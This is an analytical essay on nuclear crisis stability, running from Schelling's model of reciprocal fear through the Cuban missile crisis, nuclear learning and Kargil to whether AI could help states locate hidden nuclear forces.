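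Schelling first asked whether calm calculation could turn small fears into large ones. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being the victim of one −0.5, and simultaneous attack 0. Even a side that has decided to wait may attack anyway, through madness or accident, and both sides know the chance of this. If that chance is 0.2 for each side, the two cases in which only one attacks cancel out, so the value of waiting is

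0.8 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.64.

Attacking succeeds as a surprise only if the other side is not attacking too, so it is worth

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

Both sides should wait. But if the chance of a mad or accidental attack is 0.8, waiting is worth only 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The switch from waiting to attacking comes at 0.5. Below that level, each side can see that the other has no reason to attack out of fear, so fear does not grow. Rational players who share the same facts either stay at peace or attack at once.

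A gradual spiral of fear needs another cause, such as nervousness. The householder's hand shakes, and the burglar sees this and becomes more frightened, which frightens the householder further. Schelling found that a warning system could have the same effect even on calm governments. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will accept weaker evidence that one has begun. It is then more likely to launch because of a false alarm, which gives its rival good reason to accept weaker evidence too.

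Here is an invented version. Each side starts with a 5 per cent chance of attacking by mistake. It then raises that chance in response to the other's, so that

new chance = 5% + k × the other side's last chance,

where k measures how strongly each side reacts. If k is 0.5, the chances go from 5 per cent to 7.5, then to 8.75, and level off at 10. If k is 1.2, they go from 5 to 11, 18, 27, 37, 50 and 65 per cent. At the last step they have passed the halfway mark at which, in Schelling's example, a deliberate attack becomes the better choice.

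This analysis led Schelling to the odd conclusion that a state can be safer if its enemy has a good warning system, because an enemy that is hard to surprise has less reason to fear a surprise attack. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on the same vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

Holloway gives three reasons why no such spiral led to war, and each affects a different part of this model. First, leaders risked starting an unnecessary war if they acted on poor evidence, which gave them a reason to keep k low. Second, neither side expected to escape retaliation. If retaliation cuts the value of a successful surprise from 0.5 to 0, the tipping point in Schelling's example rises from 50 per cent to about 67. Third, the leaders knew that they all considered nuclear war a catastrophe, so each had less reason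 to suspect the other of wanting war, which lowered the starting figure.

These reasons are persuasive for the 1950s, when the two countries did not put their whole nuclear forces on high alert against each other in a crisis. In October 1962 both raised the readiness of their forces. The American bomber and missile command stayed one step below a full war footing until 21 November. Historians still know little about Soviet alert levels, so they cannot easily tell how far each side was reacting to the other.

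### What was in Cuba

In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to send nuclear missiles to Cuba in secret. He wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion, but Holloway infers from the size and make-up of the force that he cared more about the nuclear balance. Khrushchev had few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory but many shorter-range ones that could reach it from Cuba. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* describes him as deeply worried about the American lead, even as he boasted that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages".

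A U-2 photographed the missile sites on 14 October, and Kennedy saw the evidence two days later. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade and said he would treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at a country in the Americas as a Soviet attack on the United States, "requiring a full retaliatory response". The armed forces prepared to invade. Norris (2012) says in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* that the invasion could have begun on 28 October if Khrushchev had not answered positively by then.

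Kennedy and his advisers knew about the missiles in Cuba, but American intelligence had greatly underestimated the number of Soviet troops there. According to the Nuclear Museum, 41,902 Soviet soldiers were in Cuba before the crisis began, most of them in civilian clothes and posing as agricultural specialists. An invasion would therefore have met much stronger resistance than planners expected, and killed many more Soviet soldiers. Khrushchev told his colleagues that if the Americans attacked, Soviet forces in Cuba would respond, and that this could lead to a "big war".

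Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, and other officials did not believe that the nuclear warheads had reached Cuba. Norris finds that a cargo ship had unloaded 90 on 4 October and that another 68 arrived on 23 October, although 24 of those never left their ship. Thirty-six of the warheads were for the medium-range missiles that could reach Washington. Six to eight of these missiles were operational by 28 October, though nobody knows exactly how ready they were. An official who thought the warheads were still at sea would have badly underestimated the danger to American cities if a US attack on the missiles missed even one.

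Almost 100 of the remaining warheads were for tactical weapons, which the Soviet commander could have used against troops on a beach or ships offshore. On 26 October Kennedy and his senior advisers heard a briefing about launchers for the Luna, a short-range missile that could carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Coleman (2007), in *The Missiles of November, December, January, February*, finds no proof that they knew nuclear warheads for the Luna had arrived, but he finds that officials explicitly assumed this. The risk was therefore at least partly known during the last days of the crisis. Coleman shows that McNamara oversimplified when he later said that "we never in the world believed" such weapons were there.

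There was also confusion about who could order their use. In 1992 General Anatoli Gribkov, who had helped to plan the deployment, seemed to say that Khrushchev had let the local commander, General Issa Pliev, decide. Norris repeats a version of this claim, but Coleman reports that historians have corrected it. Moscow had forbidden Pliev to use the weapons without its explicit order, and a document that would have given him permission stayed unsigned in Moscow. Still, Pliev had the technical means to fire them, so only discipline would have held him back if an invasion had cut his communications and threatened to overrun the launchers.

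If he had fired, Kennedy would have faced enormous pressure to retaliate, and the plan for doing so involved about 3,500 nuclear weapons if all American forces were ready. Kennedy's advisers discussed how such an escalation might unfold. Former Secretary of State Dean Acheson proposed destroying the missiles in Cuba. When asked what would follow, he said that the Soviet Union would destroy American missiles in Turkey and that the United States would then have to destroy a missile base inside the Soviet Union. Asked what would happen after that, he replied that this was when "we hope" that cooler heads would prevail.

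### Submarine B-59

The Americans also did not know that four Soviet submarines on their way to Cuba each carried a nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American ships were pursuing one of them, B-59, and dropping small practice depth charges to signal that it should surface. The evidence for what happened next is mainly a few recollections that Soviet sailors made public more than 30 years later.

Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was on board B-59. In a 1997 talk translated by the National Security Archive (2022), he said that the submarine surfaced that night to charge its batteries. American planes flew low overhead, firing their guns and dazzling the men on the conning tower with searchlights. According to Arkhipov, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not understand what was happening. He might instinctively have ordered an emergency dive, and once the submarine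 was under water nobody would have asked whether the planes had been shooting at it or past it.

Arkhipov did not say that Savitsky ordered anything. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said in 2012 that Savitsky thought war had begun, called for a dive and told his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer was blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed Savitsky down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Three other men who served on B-59 gave accounts that support parts of this story.

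None of these witnesses except Arkhipov saw what happened on the tower. He played down the incident and was angry that a journalist had revealed it, so his silence about the order is weak evidence that there was none. Other accounts differ on when the argument took place. The National Interest's *Exposed* puts it before the submarine surfaced, and adds that the warhead needed some preparation before the crew could fire it. Savitsky probably panicked and may well have called for the torpedo. But several steps remained between his order and an explosion, so the claim that Arkhipov's word alone prevented a nuclear war is an exaggeration.

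An invasion would have made such a moment much more dangerous. On 27 October Arkhipov could correct Savitsky because the Americans were not attacking. If American troops had been landing in Cuba, a captain who concluded that war had begun would have been right, and far more likely to believe he could use his weapons. A nuclear torpedo could then have struck the invasion fleet, whose commanders would have had no reason to expect it.

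### How the crisis ended

On 26 October Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that they should stop pulling on the rope in which they had tied "the knot of war", because the knot might become too tight for either of them to undo. That day Castro suggested that Khrushchev be ready to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike if the United States invaded Cuba. Khrushchev was appalled. On 28 October he agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, the vulnerable kind Ellsberg had warned about.

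American ignorance of the tactical warheads may have made this settlement easier. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official at the time, later argued that if the US government had known about the hundred or so small nuclear weapons, it would have found it very hard to be sure that all of them had gone. Khrushchev at first meant to leave them in Cuba, and Soviet planners had considered eventually giving them to Castro. Khrushchev changed his mind in November, and the last warheads left on 1 December. Coleman is less convinced that fuller knowledge would have changed American policy. He points out that Kennedy learned on 17 November that missiles capable of carrying nuclear warheads remained in Cuba, and accepted some lasting risk.

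### Which errors did the most harm

Ignorance of what nuclear weapons do caused little of the trouble in these years. Castro may have been willing to accept a nuclear war, but he could not start one, and Khrushchev and Kennedy understood what the result of one would likely be. Their understanding limited how far they would go once a crisis had begun, but it did not keep them out of crises, because each could still hope that the other would give way first.

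Mistakes about the rival's forces were larger and easier to measure. In 1957 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have at least 20 times as many ICBMs in 1961 as it turned out to have. This overestimate fed an arms race that left Khrushchev further behind and gave him a reason to gamble in Cuba, though it did not push Eisenhower into a war or make him give way over Berlin. Failing to detect the warheads hidden in Cuba could have done much more damage, because an underestimate can lead a government to attack. It did none only because Kennedy did not invade.

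Leaders also overestimated how well they controlled their own forces. Khrushchev could forbid Pliev to use nuclear weapons but could not be sure of stopping him in battle, and nobody in Moscow could have calmed Savitsky. These failures of control became dangerous only because the two countries were already in a confrontation.

Khrushchev brought about that confrontation by misjudging what his rivals would do. He concluded from Suez that leaders who feared nuclear war would yield to threats. He rightly believed that Eisenhower and Kennedy feared it, but he wrongly assumed that this fear would make them give up West Berlin or accept missiles in Cuba. Satellites could count his launchers, but he had no comparable way to measure how much risk an American president would run, so he created crises to find out. Misjudging a rival's intentions therefore did the most harm in these years. Khrushchev's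 colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 1964 indictment. They accepted that threats were sometimes necessary, but condemned him for making threats of war into a method of conducting foreign policy.

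## After 1962: Did ignorance of nuclear weapons cause the danger?

The United States and the Soviet Union never again came as close to war as they had in October 1962. But for at least another twenty years, both governments still did not understand some of the most important effects of their own weapons. If this ignorance had made the early nuclear age dangerous, the danger should have lasted until they understood those effects.

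### What nobody yet understood about the weapons

On 9 July 1962, three months before the missile crisis, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead about 250 miles above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. *Sixty Years After, Physicists Model Electromagnetic Pulse of a Once-Secret Nuclear Test* (Boatman, 2022) recounts that street lights failed in Hawaii, about 900 miles away, and Kauai lost contact with the other islands. Gamma rays from the explosion knocked electrons out of the air below. As these electrons curved through the Earth's magnetic field, they gave off an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that drives currents through power lines and other long wires. Physicists had expected a much smaller pulse.

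The explosion did modest damage on the ground. About 1 per cent of street lights failed, according to a 1989 Sandia National Laboratories report cited by Arms Control Wonk (2011). Satellites suffered more, because the Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion, and these damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit. The Stimson Center lists a British and a Soviet satellite among those damaged. Nearly fifty years later, Conrad, Gurtman and colleagues (2010), in *Collateral Damage to Satellites from an EMP Attack*, warned that predictions of such trapped radiation could still be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100.

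The pulse mattered for pre-emption because leaders can retaliate only if their orders get through. A weapon that cut the enemy's communications would reduce a side's losses if it struck first (C1) and increase them if it was struck first (C2). In the earlier example, a C1 of 30 and a C2 of 100 gave a threshold of 0.3. If the pulse changed them to 20 and 110, the threshold would fall to about 0.18. Before the test, ignorance of the pulse may therefore have made both sides less tempted to strike first, although it also left them trusting communications that a war might have destroyed.

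American planners left fire out of their damage estimates for more than half a century. In *Whole World on Fire*, Eden traces this to the air force's doctrine of precision bombing, which led its experts to become very good at predicting blast but not to build comparable knowledge of fire.

Zimmerman (2005), in a review also titled *Whole World on Fire*, objected that specialists had long understood the danger. The physicist Hans Bethe published maps in 1950 comparing the effects of small and very large bombs. But no one, including planners, had a reliable way to calculate mass fires until the 1980s. Zimmerman accuses Eden of alleging a conspiracy, but the organisational habit Eden blames is close to the inertia Zimmerman describes. The missing calculations are a good explanation for the early omission of fire, but a weaker one for why planners nearly included it in the early 1990s and then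 did not.

Ignoring fire damage probably contributed more to the arms race than to any crisis. If fire spreads 1.5 times as far as blast, for example, it covers 2.25 times the area, and a planner who ignores it may order more than twice as many bombs as needed. Eden concludes that the United States built far more warheads, and far more destructive ones, than its war plans required.

The last of the late discoveries also concerned fire. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter". Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson calculated a milder cooling in 1986, but Joshua Coupe and colleagues again found a severe one in 2019, using modern climate models. Scientists are still divided, as Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*.

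Congress ordered a review of the question from the National Academies. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found the greatest uncertainty about the fires and their smoke, and about how ecosystems and people would respond. It also warned that errors accumulate from one step to the next. If scientists knew the amount of material that burns, the share that becomes soot and the share of soot that rises high enough to matter each only to within a factor of two, their estimate of the soot reaching that height could be eight times too high or too low.

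A nuclear winter would ruin the attacker's harvests as well as the victim's. Like the worldwide fallout that Kurchatov feared, it would harm a country that struck first even if nobody retaliated. For most of the Cold War, leaders did not know about this reason for restraint, but they showed restraint anyway.

None of these gaps had closed when Soviet-American crises became rarer. In *How Dangerous?*, Gavin (2020) writes that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis. There were frightening moments, including an American nuclear alert during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war and Soviet fears of attack in 1983, but nothing like the series of ultimatums between 1958 and 1962. Ignorance of the weapons' physical effects was evidently not enough to cause such crises.

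Leaders may already have known enough about how terrible a nuclear war would be. In the earlier example of a dispute over a stake worth 5, learning that a nuclear war would mean a loss of 100 instead of 10 cuts the acceptable risk of war from 50 per cent to 5. Learning later that the loss would be 200 cuts it only to 2.5 per cent. Eisenhower and Khrushchev had made the first of these discoveries by 1955. After that, learning more about how terrible a war would be could change little, though learning who would gain by striking first could still change a great deal.

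### Nye's account of nuclear learning

In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (1987) described in more detail what the superpowers had come to understand. He found different degrees of learning about five subjects: the weapons' destructive power, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race and the forces that deterrence requires. He also distinguished learning that changes only a government's methods from learning that makes it reconsider its goals. After Berlin, for instance, Khrushchev could have decided to time his next threat better or to stop making threats.

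The two governments learned early how destructive nuclear weapons were. Nye later compared this knowledge to a crystal ball. He told the Harvard Kennedy School that the leaders of August 1914 might not have gone to war if they had seen a picture of 1918, with tens of millions dead and their own thrones gone. But some in the Soviet military resisted even this lesson. In 1965 a Soviet general, Nikolai Talenskii, called the idea that thermonuclear war could still serve politics a dangerous illusion, and a lieutenant colonel named Rybkin replied that rejecting the possibility of victory led to "moral disarmament".

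Washington and Moscow gave the problem of control much more attention after the Cuban missile crisis. They set up a direct communications link in 1963 and agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent naval incidents. American engineers also fitted many weapons with coded locks, the kind of physical control that General Pliev's weapons in Cuba had lacked.

American officials changed their minds about the spread of nuclear weapons within a few years. Gavin shows that until the mid-1960s most of them regretted the spread but thought they could do little about it. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, even suggested giving nuclear weapons to India and Japan. After China's first test in October 1964, President Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, to study the question. The committee recommended giving non-proliferation much higher priority, and Johnson's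 support for that change helped lead to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty too. Gavin doubts that fear of nuclear war was the main American motive, since other countries' nuclear weapons would also limit what the United States could do.

Agreements to limit the arms race came later and did not go as far. In 1972 the two countries limited missile defences and some offensive weapons, but Gavin suggests that these agreements angered the Soviet military and unsettled America's allies, and so may have helped undermine the calmer relations of that decade.

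The two sides agreed least about what forces deterrence requires. The United States kept planning to attack Soviet nuclear forces even after the Soviet Union acquired a secure second-strike capability. When James Schlesinger became secretary of defense in 1973 and examined the war plan, he was stunned that it still called for the rigid, massive attack everyone thought Kennedy had discarded. Still, one side sometimes learned from watching the other. American air force officers decided it might be safe enough to keep rail-mobile missiles in garrisons after seeing the Soviet Union do it.

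This uneven record fits the decline in crises fairly well. The superpowers became safer after they had learned more about controlling their weapons and about each other's limits, even though they still disagreed about forces and strategy. But the agreements could also have resulted from calmer relations, because it is easier for two governments to negotiate a telephone line once they have stopped issuing ultimatums.

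### Do new nuclear states become calmer with time?

Other countries provide another way to check the effect of experience. Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, used several statistical models to study how often the target responds with military action in militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. States that have just acquired nuclear weapons are significantly more likely to respond this way when challenged, and their opponents are more likely to do so when these new nuclear states challenge them. Both effects reverse over time.

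Suppose, as an invented example of such a reversal, that acquiring the bomb multiplies the odds of a military reply by 1.65, and that those odds then fall by 2.5 per cent a year. After 20 years, the odds are about the same as for a state without the bomb. After 40, they are some 40 per cent lower. A researcher who compared nuclear with non-nuclear states, but ignored how long the nuclear states had owned their weapons, might find no effect.

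Bell and Miller (2015) compared pairs of states in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*. They found that two nuclear powers are not significantly less likely to fight a war than other pairs, and no more or less likely to clash below the level of war. Robert Rauchhaus had reported a strong peaceful effect in 2009, with figures implying that such pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. Bell and Miller (2013) attributed this result to a computational error. An estimate that large often results from too little data. If a group contains no wars, a standard model can fit it best by making war infinitely unlikely, and the software stops at some enormous number.

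The lack of wars between nuclear powers may be only weak evidence that nuclear weapons prevent war. Suppose that an ordinary pair of states has a one in 1,000 chance of going to war in any year, and that the data cover a combined 500 years of relations between nuclear pairs (ten pairs for 50 years each, say). Even if nuclear weapons made no difference, there would be a 61 per cent chance of finding no wars. Bell and Miller point out that nuclear powers also have other reasons not to fight each other. Most of them are far apart, and a conventional war between great powers would be very destructive. But an effect would be hard to detect clearly in so few cases, so Bell and Miller's result does not prove that nuclear weapons have no effect.

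Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, but not more war, when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. They think this happens because new nuclear powers widen their interests and quarrel with countries they had not fought before. Suh (2023) reanalysed their data in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* Their method had pooled very different pairs of states, and the emboldening effect was no longer robust once Suh accounted for those differences. Suh did find robust evidence that other states were less likely to target a nuclear power in a dispute.

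The answer also depends on what counts as conflict. *Nuclear Weapons as Shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) studied all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear states were slower to turn to violence, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. It also found that states still working on a bomb were more prone to crises. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) added indirect conflicts to the data and found that pairs of nuclear powers were significantly more likely to have them.

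Together, these studies make it hard to believe that nuclear weapons either abolish conflict or greatly increase it. Horowitz's result is the most relevant to learning, but he measures only how long a state has had the bomb, not what its leaders learned in that time.

### Fear as a teacher

The political scientist Michael Cohen argues in *Fear and Learning in Tehran* (2015) that knowledge alone does not make leaders cautious. They become cautious only after they have gone to the brink themselves and expected a nuclear war within hours or days. Cohen develops the argument in *When Proliferation Causes Peace* (2017), using the Soviet Union and Pakistan as his main cases.

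Cohen draws on psychological experiments in which people who were shown frightening images, such as snakes or the September 11 attacks, then took fewer risks than others, as long as they felt they had some control over the danger. He reasons that leaders in a nuclear crisis feel both fear and some control, so they later avoid any policy that might bring them back to the brink of nuclear war. He thinks the effect should be much stronger in a leader facing a real war than in a student looking at a picture, but no experiment can test that.

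Khrushchev is his best example. Khrushchev already knew the facts about nuclear weapons when he made threats over Suez and Berlin, but he stopped making such threats after the Cuban missile crisis. He said that December that "it would have been insane not to have been scared." He did not try to return the missiles to Cuba, he tolerated the situation in West Berlin, and he made concessions in talks on a nuclear test ban.

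Mao went through something similar in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test. After Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed river island, Mao came to fear that the Soviet Union would retaliate with nuclear weapons. He had China's leaders leave Beijing. In October, his government feared that an aircraft due to bring Soviet negotiators was part of a surprise attack, and it put its missile forces on their highest alert. China has not used force against the Soviet Union or Russia since 1969.

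Cohen makes a good case against some of the other explanations. The balance of forces hardly changed when Khrushchev and Mao became cautious, and both had been secure in power when they took their greatest risks. But fear is difficult to separate from ordinary learning. Khrushchev left the Cuban crisis frightened, but he had also learned that a second American president would not give way, and either would have been a reason to stop. It is also hard to establish how frightened a leader was without looking at what he did next, which is what the fear is supposed to explain.

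Fear could make a leader who feels no control less cautious. Cohen warns that a government would be most likely to use its nuclear weapons if it thought an enemy was about to overthrow it. Frightening a new nuclear power to teach it caution would therefore be dangerous.

### Kargil, 1999

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Early the next year, about 1,500 Pakistani paramilitary soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries, and occupied high ground near Kargil that overlooked India's main supply route in the far north. Indian soldiers fought their way up the slopes and had driven the Pakistanis back by early July. The United States pressed Pakistan to withdraw, and the fighting ended that month with the Line of Control restored.

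T. Negeen Pegahi of the US Naval War College argues in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* that the bomb did not make Pakistan bold. Four generals planned the operation, and researchers who later had access to them concluded that they acted "as if they lived in a pre-nuclear, conventional world". The generals expected to seize the heights before India could react and then bargain from there. They based their calculations on steep slopes, the coming monsoon and Indian troops already worn out by fighting an insurgency.

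Pegahi gives another explanation for the timing. General Pervez Musharraf, who had proposed such an operation for years, became head of the army in October 1998. Earlier army chiefs or prime ministers had rejected the idea as too risky, but Nawaz Sharif, the prime minister in 1999, knew little about such matters. The generals also thought that an Indian attack was imminent and that the world was losing interest in Kashmir. These factors could explain the decision without the bomb. But Musharraf was appointed only five months after the tests, so we cannot tell from a single case whether the plan went ahead because of the new commander or because the bomb made it seem less risky.

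Historians disagree about India's restraint as well. In 1999 Indian forces had orders not to cross the Line of Control, although in 1965 India had answered a Pakistani attack in Kashmir by opening a second front. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, finds nuclear deterrence the most convincing reason a full-scale war did not follow. Pegahi replies that the threat was much smaller than in 1965, when some 30,000 Pakistanis crossed the line and about 7,000 people died in the war. In 1999 about 1,500 crossed and about 700 people died. India wanted only to remove the intruders, and attacking them directly was the surest way to do that.

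The statistics also depend on which estimate of deaths in Kargil is used. Researchers usually count a conflict as a war only if at least 1,000 people die in battle, and estimates for Kargil fall on both sides of that line. Nuclear powers have fought each other so rarely that counting Kargil as a war can change the recorded number of wars between them from none to one.

If Pegahi is right about the generals, they misjudged how fiercely India would respond and seem to have given little thought to what might happen if two nuclear powers went on fighting. These errors had nothing to do with ignorance of blast or radiation. This account counts against the idea that the bomb emboldened them, but it is hardly reassuring. The researchers also relied partly on the generals' own accounts, and the generals had reasons to deny risking nuclear war after their operation failed.

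Kargil did not make Musharraf cautious. After gunmen attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001, the Indian and Pakistani armies faced each other for ten months. In late May 2002, after another attack, India threatened to invade. Musharraf, by then president, tested missiles and threatened a nuclear response. Cohen finds that Musharraf came to fear at this point that nuclear war was imminent, and that he chose secret diplomacy afterwards. Deaths in the Kashmir conflict rose from 30 in 1988 to more than 4,500 in 2001, then fell almost to their 1980s level by 2012.

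The United States was also pressing Pakistan to stop supporting militants at that time. Cohen admits that this makes the role of fear hard to isolate, but argues that Pakistan made no meaningful concessions to Washington. His evidence for the fear includes newspaper coverage, which was about eight times heavier in the last week of May 2002 than after the attack on parliament. Coverage is a better measure of the country's alarm than of Musharraf's own. The calm also did not last. In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought for four days after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan for the attack, and Pakistan denied any involvement. If a frightening crisis teaches leaders caution, their successors may have to learn it again.

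### Other explanations for the early danger

Perhaps the early crises came from real conflicts of interest and ended when the two sides settled them. Gavin argues that Khrushchev acted over Berlin largely to stop American policies that were leading towards a nuclear-armed West German army. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, so Moscow had reason to risk a good deal to prevent that. By the end of the 1960s the Berlin Wall had stabilised East Germany, and West Germany had agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. On this view, the crises could stop without leaders learning anything.

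This explains where and when the crises happened better than ignorance does, but it is less good at explaining why Khrushchev pressed a serious grievance with deadlines and threats.

Another possible explanation for the danger is that nuclear weapons were vulnerable. Around 1960, each side could hope to destroy part of the other's forces on the ground. Missiles in submarines and hardened silos later made this much harder. In the model of pre-emption, C1 rose and the temptation to strike first declined. But vulnerability can also make leaders careful about starting a fight. In the model in Trager (2024), *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely. The superpowers did avoid conventional war with each other between 1958 and 1962, though they took many other risks. Vulnerability therefore helps explain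 how badly those crises could have ended more than why they began.

Some kinds of ignorance may have kept the peace. American intelligence credited the Soviet Union with very few intercontinental missiles in 1962, but an attacker would have had to destroy all of them. If an American planner had estimated a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of the 36 that Holloway counts, his chance of destroying them all would still have been only about 16 per cent, and he could not have been sure of the 95 per cent. Wohlstetter's objection that a defender's ignorance protects nobody doesn't apply here, because it was the would-be attacker who was uncertain. But this uncertainty can't explain why relations became calmer after 1962, since satellites were by then giving both sides a better view of each other's forces. Weapons that were harder to destroy could have made up for the lost uncertainty.

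The historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom Nye quotes, suspected that American officials were cautious less from fear of escalation than from "moral and public relations-sensibilities." The political scientist John Mueller went further and argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to the long peace between the superpowers. He reasoned that the United States and the Soviet Union had just been through the Second World War, were fairly content with what they had gained from it, and knew that even a conventional war could be ruinous. In his comparison, jumping from a fiftieth-floor window is a more horrible thought than jumping from the fifth floor, but anyone reasonably satisfied with life will do neither.

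If Mueller is right, ignorance of nuclear weapons could not have mattered much either. Gavin partly agrees. He thinks war between an exhausted Soviet Union and a United States that wanted no territory was far from inevitable, even without the bomb. But he also thinks the Berlin and Cuban crises would have been unlikely without nuclear weapons, and it is hard to see what the Cuban crisis would have been about. Mueller's argument better explains the absence of a third world war than how close the superpowers came to one.

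These explanations can be combined. Disputes over Germany and Cuba gave the leaders reasons for conflict, and vulnerable forces made mistakes more dangerous. Khrushchev's false belief about how his rivals would respond helps explain why he pushed both disputes as far as he did. But there is little evidence that he or Kennedy would have acted very differently had they known about firestorms or nuclear winter.

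### What so few cases can show

Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, and nobody has fought a war in which both sides used them. Researchers therefore have to explain why such a war did not happen. Nye compares this problem to having a sign on his front door that reads "No Elephants". If there are no elephants in the house, the sign may have worked, or there may never have been any elephants nearby. Historians of near misses have a related problem, because they must judge how likely a war was from crises that all ended without one.

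Experience also tends to increase while other things are changing. The Soviet Union had a few dozen intercontinental missiles in 1962 and more than a thousand a decade later, many of them in protected silos. Over the same years its leaders gained experience and its relations with the United States improved. A statistical model can't separate the effects of these changes if they nearly always occur together.

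China comes closest to separating the effect of experience from the effect of a large arsenal, because it kept a small nuclear force for decades after its first test in 1964. American officials had feared Mao more than almost any other leader, yet Good Authority notes that China's foreign policy was arguably less disruptive after it got the bomb. That suggests a state does not need a huge arsenal to become more careful with a nuclear rival. But China invaded Vietnam, which had no nuclear weapons, in 1979. Better relations with Washington may also explain some of the change. They began soon after the 1969 war scare with the Soviet Union and gave China a powerful partner against the Soviets at about the time Mao would have been learning caution.

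## 2018–2026: Could AI expose nuclear forces to attack, and do rivals believe it could?

Nuclear powers protect much of their ability to retaliate by hiding their weapons. Britain and the United States send missile submarines deep into the ocean, and Russia and China also drive missiles around on large trucks. An attacker who knew where all these weapons were could destroy most of them fairly easily. AI is good at finding faint patterns in large amounts of data, so it might help an attacker locate the weapons.

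Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, argued that an AI system for locating missiles could upset deterrence even if it did not work. A government that thought its missiles had become visible would act on that belief, perhaps by building more missiles or firing early in a crisis. They suspected a system that almost worked could be more dangerous than one that worked fully.

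Their paper grew out of three workshops that RAND held in 2017, where AI researchers and nuclear specialists tried to think ahead to 2040. The nuclear specialists were more impressed by AI than some of the AI researchers were. One group, made up mostly of nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could let a state track its enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group disagreed. Its members included a prominent expert on training one AI system to produce fakes that fool another, and they thought states could use similar tricks to hide their launchers.

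Geist and Lohn also used a RAND model of an attack on a mobile missile launcher. Even if a satellite shows exactly where the launcher is, the launcher can move before the weapon arrives. At 60 kilometres an hour, for example, it could be anywhere within 10 kilometres after ten minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If the weapon took five minutes, the area would be a quarter as large. RAND calculated that an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads to cover one launcher from ten minutes away, but only one or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by.

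AI would therefore help an attacker most if it had already moved its weapons close to the launchers. A country that saw such weapons gathering near its borders might decide it had to use its missiles or lose them. Geist and Lohn suggested that rivals could reduce this danger by agreeing to keep such weapons at a distance, with checks to make sure they did.

### What a disarming strike would require

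Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani wrote about this problem in Foreign Affairs in 2025. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, they described three ways an attacker could escape retaliation: destroy the enemy's weapons, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles fired in response.

An attacker must find the weapons before destroying them. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are very quiet against the background noise of the ocean. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide. AI might help an attacker find them by combining data from different kinds of sensor (sensor fusion). A system could compare underwater sound recordings with the slight magnetic disturbance from a steel hull and with satellite radar images of possible wakes. It could also search satellite images for launchers on land much faster than human analysts can.

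The attacker must then hit the submarines, mobile launchers, silos and bombers at nearly the same time, before their crews can respond. Missing even one target could be disastrous because, according to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads.

Suppose there are 100 targets and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is

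0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

There would be a nearly two-in-three chance that at least one weapon survived. To have about a 90 per cent chance of destroying every target, the attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one.

The attacker would also need to know that it could do so. A tester would need about 3,000 realistic trials in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below one in a thousand. Nobody can run even one such trial against another country's nuclear forces. Failures also may not be independent. If planners think there is a one-in-five chance that the enemy has decoys their system cannot recognise, and those decoys would save some of the weapons, their chance of complete success cannot exceed 80 per cent, however accurate their missiles are.

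Specialists disagree about whether an attacker needs complete success. Most academics think that even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would do so much damage that destroying the rest would hardly count as winning. But the American government has long sought the ability to limit the damage from a nuclear war, because it considers losing two cities very different from losing twenty. In the earlier model of pre-emption, an AI system that cut the expected loss from striking first (C1) from 90 to 60 would lower the threshold for striking first from 0.9 to 0.6 if the loss from being struck first (C2) stayed at 100. That would not make an unprovoked attack attractive, but it could matter to a leader who already feared being attacked.

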